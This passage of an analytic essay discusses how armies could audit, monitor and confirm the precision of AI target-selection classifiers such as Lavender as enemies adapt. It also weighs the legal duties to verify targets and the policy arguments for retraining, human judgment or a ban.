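An audit during use can measure how often a classifier's flags are wrong after an enemy has adapted, which tests before use cannot do. Staff draw names at random from those the classifier has flagged, investigate each one, and count the mistakes. They need evidence that the classifier did not use and a definition of "member" fixed in advance, or they will tend to repeat its errors.

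Suppose an army wants to know whether precision has fallen from p₀ = 90% to p₁ = 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The standard approximation for the number of names to check is

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here that gives

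n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 69.

An exact calculation is slightly less favourable, requiring 78 names and an alarm if 13 or more are wrong. The approximate number also rises quickly under less convenient assumptions, which the table applies one at a time.

| Assumption | Names to check |
|---|---|
| As above | 69 |
| The army wants a 95% chance of noticing the fall | 133 |
| The old figure of 90% is itself an estimate from a sample | 157, with as many in the old sample |
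| Auditors misjudge one name in ten, in either direction | 157 |
| Precision has fallen only to 85% | 253 |

Israeli staff reportedly checked several hundred names for Lavender, which is more than enough to meet the required sample of 78. The difficulty is time. A serious investigation of one person may take days. If the audit team completes ten a week, it will need nearly eight weeks, and Ukraine's first JDAM bombs lost accuracy within weeks of their introduction. If the army attacks 100 people a week from the list and precision fell from 90% to 80% on the first day, 160 of the 800 people attacked by the end of the audit will have been wrongly listed, compared with 80 at the old precision.

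The result may also be wrong. If the enemy adapts halfway through, half of the audited names come from the old conditions and half from the new, and the chance of an alarm drops from 81% to about 40%. The enemy may change its habits again before a second audit can resolve the doubt.

Auditors can save time by evaluating the evidence after every name. They start with the number 1, double it for each wrong name and multiply it by 8/9 for each right one. Each factor is the probability of that result at 80% precision divided by its probability at 90%. If the number reaches 16, they raise the alarm, and if it falls to 0.21, they conclude that precision has held. The risks of error are about the same as before, but when precision has fallen to 80%, the test takes only 40 to 50 names on average, which is still more than a month at ten names a week. Audits are much better at catching a large drop.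 If precision has fallen to 50%, checking eight names and raising the alarm at three mistakes will catch it about 85% of the time.

None of this reveals whom the classifier has missed. In the phone-records example, 0.4% of the people not flagged were members at first, and 1.2% were after evasion had halved recall. An audit of 600 unflagged people would find about two members in the first case and seven in the second, a difference that is usually large enough to notice. But the army would have to investigate 600 randomly chosen people, nearly all of them civilians, thoroughly enough to recognise a fighter who is hiding. Sending a patrol to check 600 randomly chosen barns for launchers would be much easier.

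### Faster warnings and repeated checks

Drift monitoring is quicker because it doesn't require knowing the true answers. Software compares incoming data with the test data and warns if phone calls, images or scores differ. It might well have caught the Air Force's failure with missile images from an unfamiliar angle. In the phone-records example, evasion shortens the list by almost half, which a monitor would detect at once.

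Drift monitoring detects changes in the features, P(X), but not in their meaning, P(Y | X). If fighters swap phones with civilians who agree to keep up the same calls and journeys, the records look the same as before, but the names attached to them are wrong. Monitoring also produces false alarms, because everyone's movements change after a battle and, with millions of records, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. If warnings arrive every day, a commander can't tell from them whether the list is still sound.

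Independent confirmation checks one target at a time. The worst list in the phone-records example contains 8,000 members and 5,880 other people, so its precision is 58%. Suppose a second source, perhaps direct observation, confirms 90% of the members and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. Of the 7,494 people it confirms, 7,200 are members, so precision rises to 96%. If the second source partly depends on the same phones, and still confirms 90% of the members but wrongly confirms half of the others, precision rises to only 71%.

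Confirming each target is the most robust of these methods, because it can work even when nobody knows how far the classifier has decayed. It also helps audit the classifier. If confirmers who used to reject one name in ten begin to reject three in ten, the classifier has probably got worse. But confirmation requires time and skilled staff for every target, and an enemy who learns what counts as confirmation can try to fake that too.

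Expiry dates would make it harder to use old information by accident. A record that a building is military could lapse unless someone reconfirms the building's purpose. This might have exposed the outdated entry for the school in Minab. Accuracy figures could also have expiry dates. Each figure would be recorded with the test date, the threshold, the population and the definition of a correct answer, and would expire early if any of these changed or if the enemy was known to have learned of the system.

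The right interval between renewals is a guess, though a red team's results and the history of similar systems can inform it. It may reasonably be ten years for a bridge but less than ten days for a phone. Renewal can become a formality, as the reviews of the Minab building apparently did, so it should require new evidence, such as a recent image or a fresh sample of audited names, as well as a signature.

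### The duty to verify targets

The law of war sets no maximum error rate. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is neither civilian nor specially protected. Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether that person is one. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

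The duty to verify targets applies to each attack, whereas an error rate is an average over many. If 90% of the people a model flags are valid targets, that might be one reason to investigate a flagged man, but it does not excuse an officer from a feasible check that could show the man is among the other 10%. An officer who relies on the figure also needs grounds to believe it still holds. Those grounds are weak, however large the test was, if the test predates a mass evacuation or the army has since lowered the threshold for flagging people. Lawyers disagree about how certain an attacker must be, and what counts as "feasible" can depend on the pressure of combat. Troops under fire can more easily cite that pressure to justify skipping a check than planners working from a list they compiled months earlier.

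### Competing answers to an adaptive enemy

People who accept that a past accuracy figure may not hold still disagree about what an army should do. One answer is to retrain models faster than the enemy can adapt. On this view, no model has to stay valid for long, and each evasion takes the enemy effort. The evidence for this approach includes malware detectors, which regained much of their lost accuracy after retraining, and Maven's models, which companies retrained overnight to recognise Russian tanks. Suppose the enemy changes his methods every eight weeks, and each change cuts precision from 90% to 60% until the army responds. An army that responds in two weeks averages 82.5% precision, and one that takes six weeks averages 67.5%.

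Noticing the change and obtaining correct labels for the new behaviour usually delay the army's response more than computing does, and the audit figures suggest how long these steps can take when the targets are people. If the army saves time by letting the model label its own cases, the model may train on its own mistakes. The enemy can also feed it false examples. Each retrained model goes into use with no record of accuracy against an enemy who has had time to study it. Fast retraining is a much more convincing remedy for models that identify tanks, which analysts can label from a photograph, than for models that identify members of an armed group.

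Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) gives the main argument for relying on people. In their view, AI makes prediction easier, but predictions are valuable only with good data and sound judgment about what matters and what to do. In war, data are often scarce or misleading, commanders often disagree about aims, and the enemy has strong reasons to attack the data and create situations the designers did not foresee. Easier prediction therefore makes human judgment more important. They expect AI to do best at orderly tasks such as supply and maintenance. A person can notice that the problem has changed in a way the model does not represent, for example that men who sleep in a different house each night are now refugees.

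The Pentagon also appeals to human control. An official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. However, the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not an operator in the loop, and sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and engage targets without an operator. As it stood in June 2026, a Senate defence bill would have put a similar phrase into the law on planning attacks without explaining what level is appropriate. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by putting the human decision to use force into law.

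Human review takes more time than fast campaigns allow. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day would have needed 37 days to spend one hour on each of the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked. CSIS argues that when armies use unmanned systems in large numbers, people will not be able to process the volume of data or keep up with the pace of decisions. An officer with 20 seconds per name adds little judgment, whatever the rules require. People can also be deceived, as the dummy tanks in Kosovo showed. Defenders of human judgment can reply that an army sets its own pace in a planned campaign and could attack fewer targets if it cannot examine 1,000 in a day. That reply is much weaker for a ship defending itself against incoming missiles.

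Other proposals would build the enemy's reaction into the model, using causal graphs and game theory. Before precision falls, analysts would ask which features a fighter can easily change, what he would do if he knew the rule, and how bad the result could be. In the Kenyan phone experiment, a rule designed to account for manipulation kept more of its accuracy after the rules were disclosed than an ordinary rule did. A red team can also challenge each of the model's stated assumptions.

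The objection is that nobody can measure the main inputs to these models. Armed groups don't take part in experiments on how hard it is for them to change phones, and their aims may include getting the wrong people killed. A model with invented inputs can produce a worst-case error rate to two decimal places, and a commander may trust that figure more than an estimate labelled as a guess. These models are probably more useful for deciding what to test and which records to distrust than for supplying error rates.

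The most restrictive option is to bar such systems from selecting people. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target human beings. That proposal concerns weapons, but the statistical argument for restriction also applies to target lists. Auditors often cannot verify whether someone belongs to an armed group, people wrongly listed cannot appeal, and the strike may destroy the records that would show an error. The enemy also tries to make new cases differ from those tested. An army that cannot give a valid error rate for the next name cannot know whether the risk to civilians is one it would accept. The argument is weaker for radars that must transmit to work, because errors are easier to discover and the transmissions are harder to fake.

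Opponents of a ban answer that officers working without classifiers also make errors, usually at a rate no one has measured. Long before classifiers, officers chose targets badly because they relied on outdated maps or informants with grudges. If a classifier followed by a proper investigation would put fewer civilians on the list than officers working alone, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. CSIS adds that caution carries its own risk while Russia learns from autonomous systems it already uses in Ukraine. The comparison with unaided officers is the right one, but it requires both error rates under current conditions, and armies have published neither.

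An army could avoid part of this dispute by letting software remove people and places from a target list but not add any. A mistake would then usually mean a missed strike rather than a dead civilian, so an error rate that is uncertain by ten percentage points would matter less. The enemy could still exploit this rule by making fighters look like civilians, which it already has reason to do.
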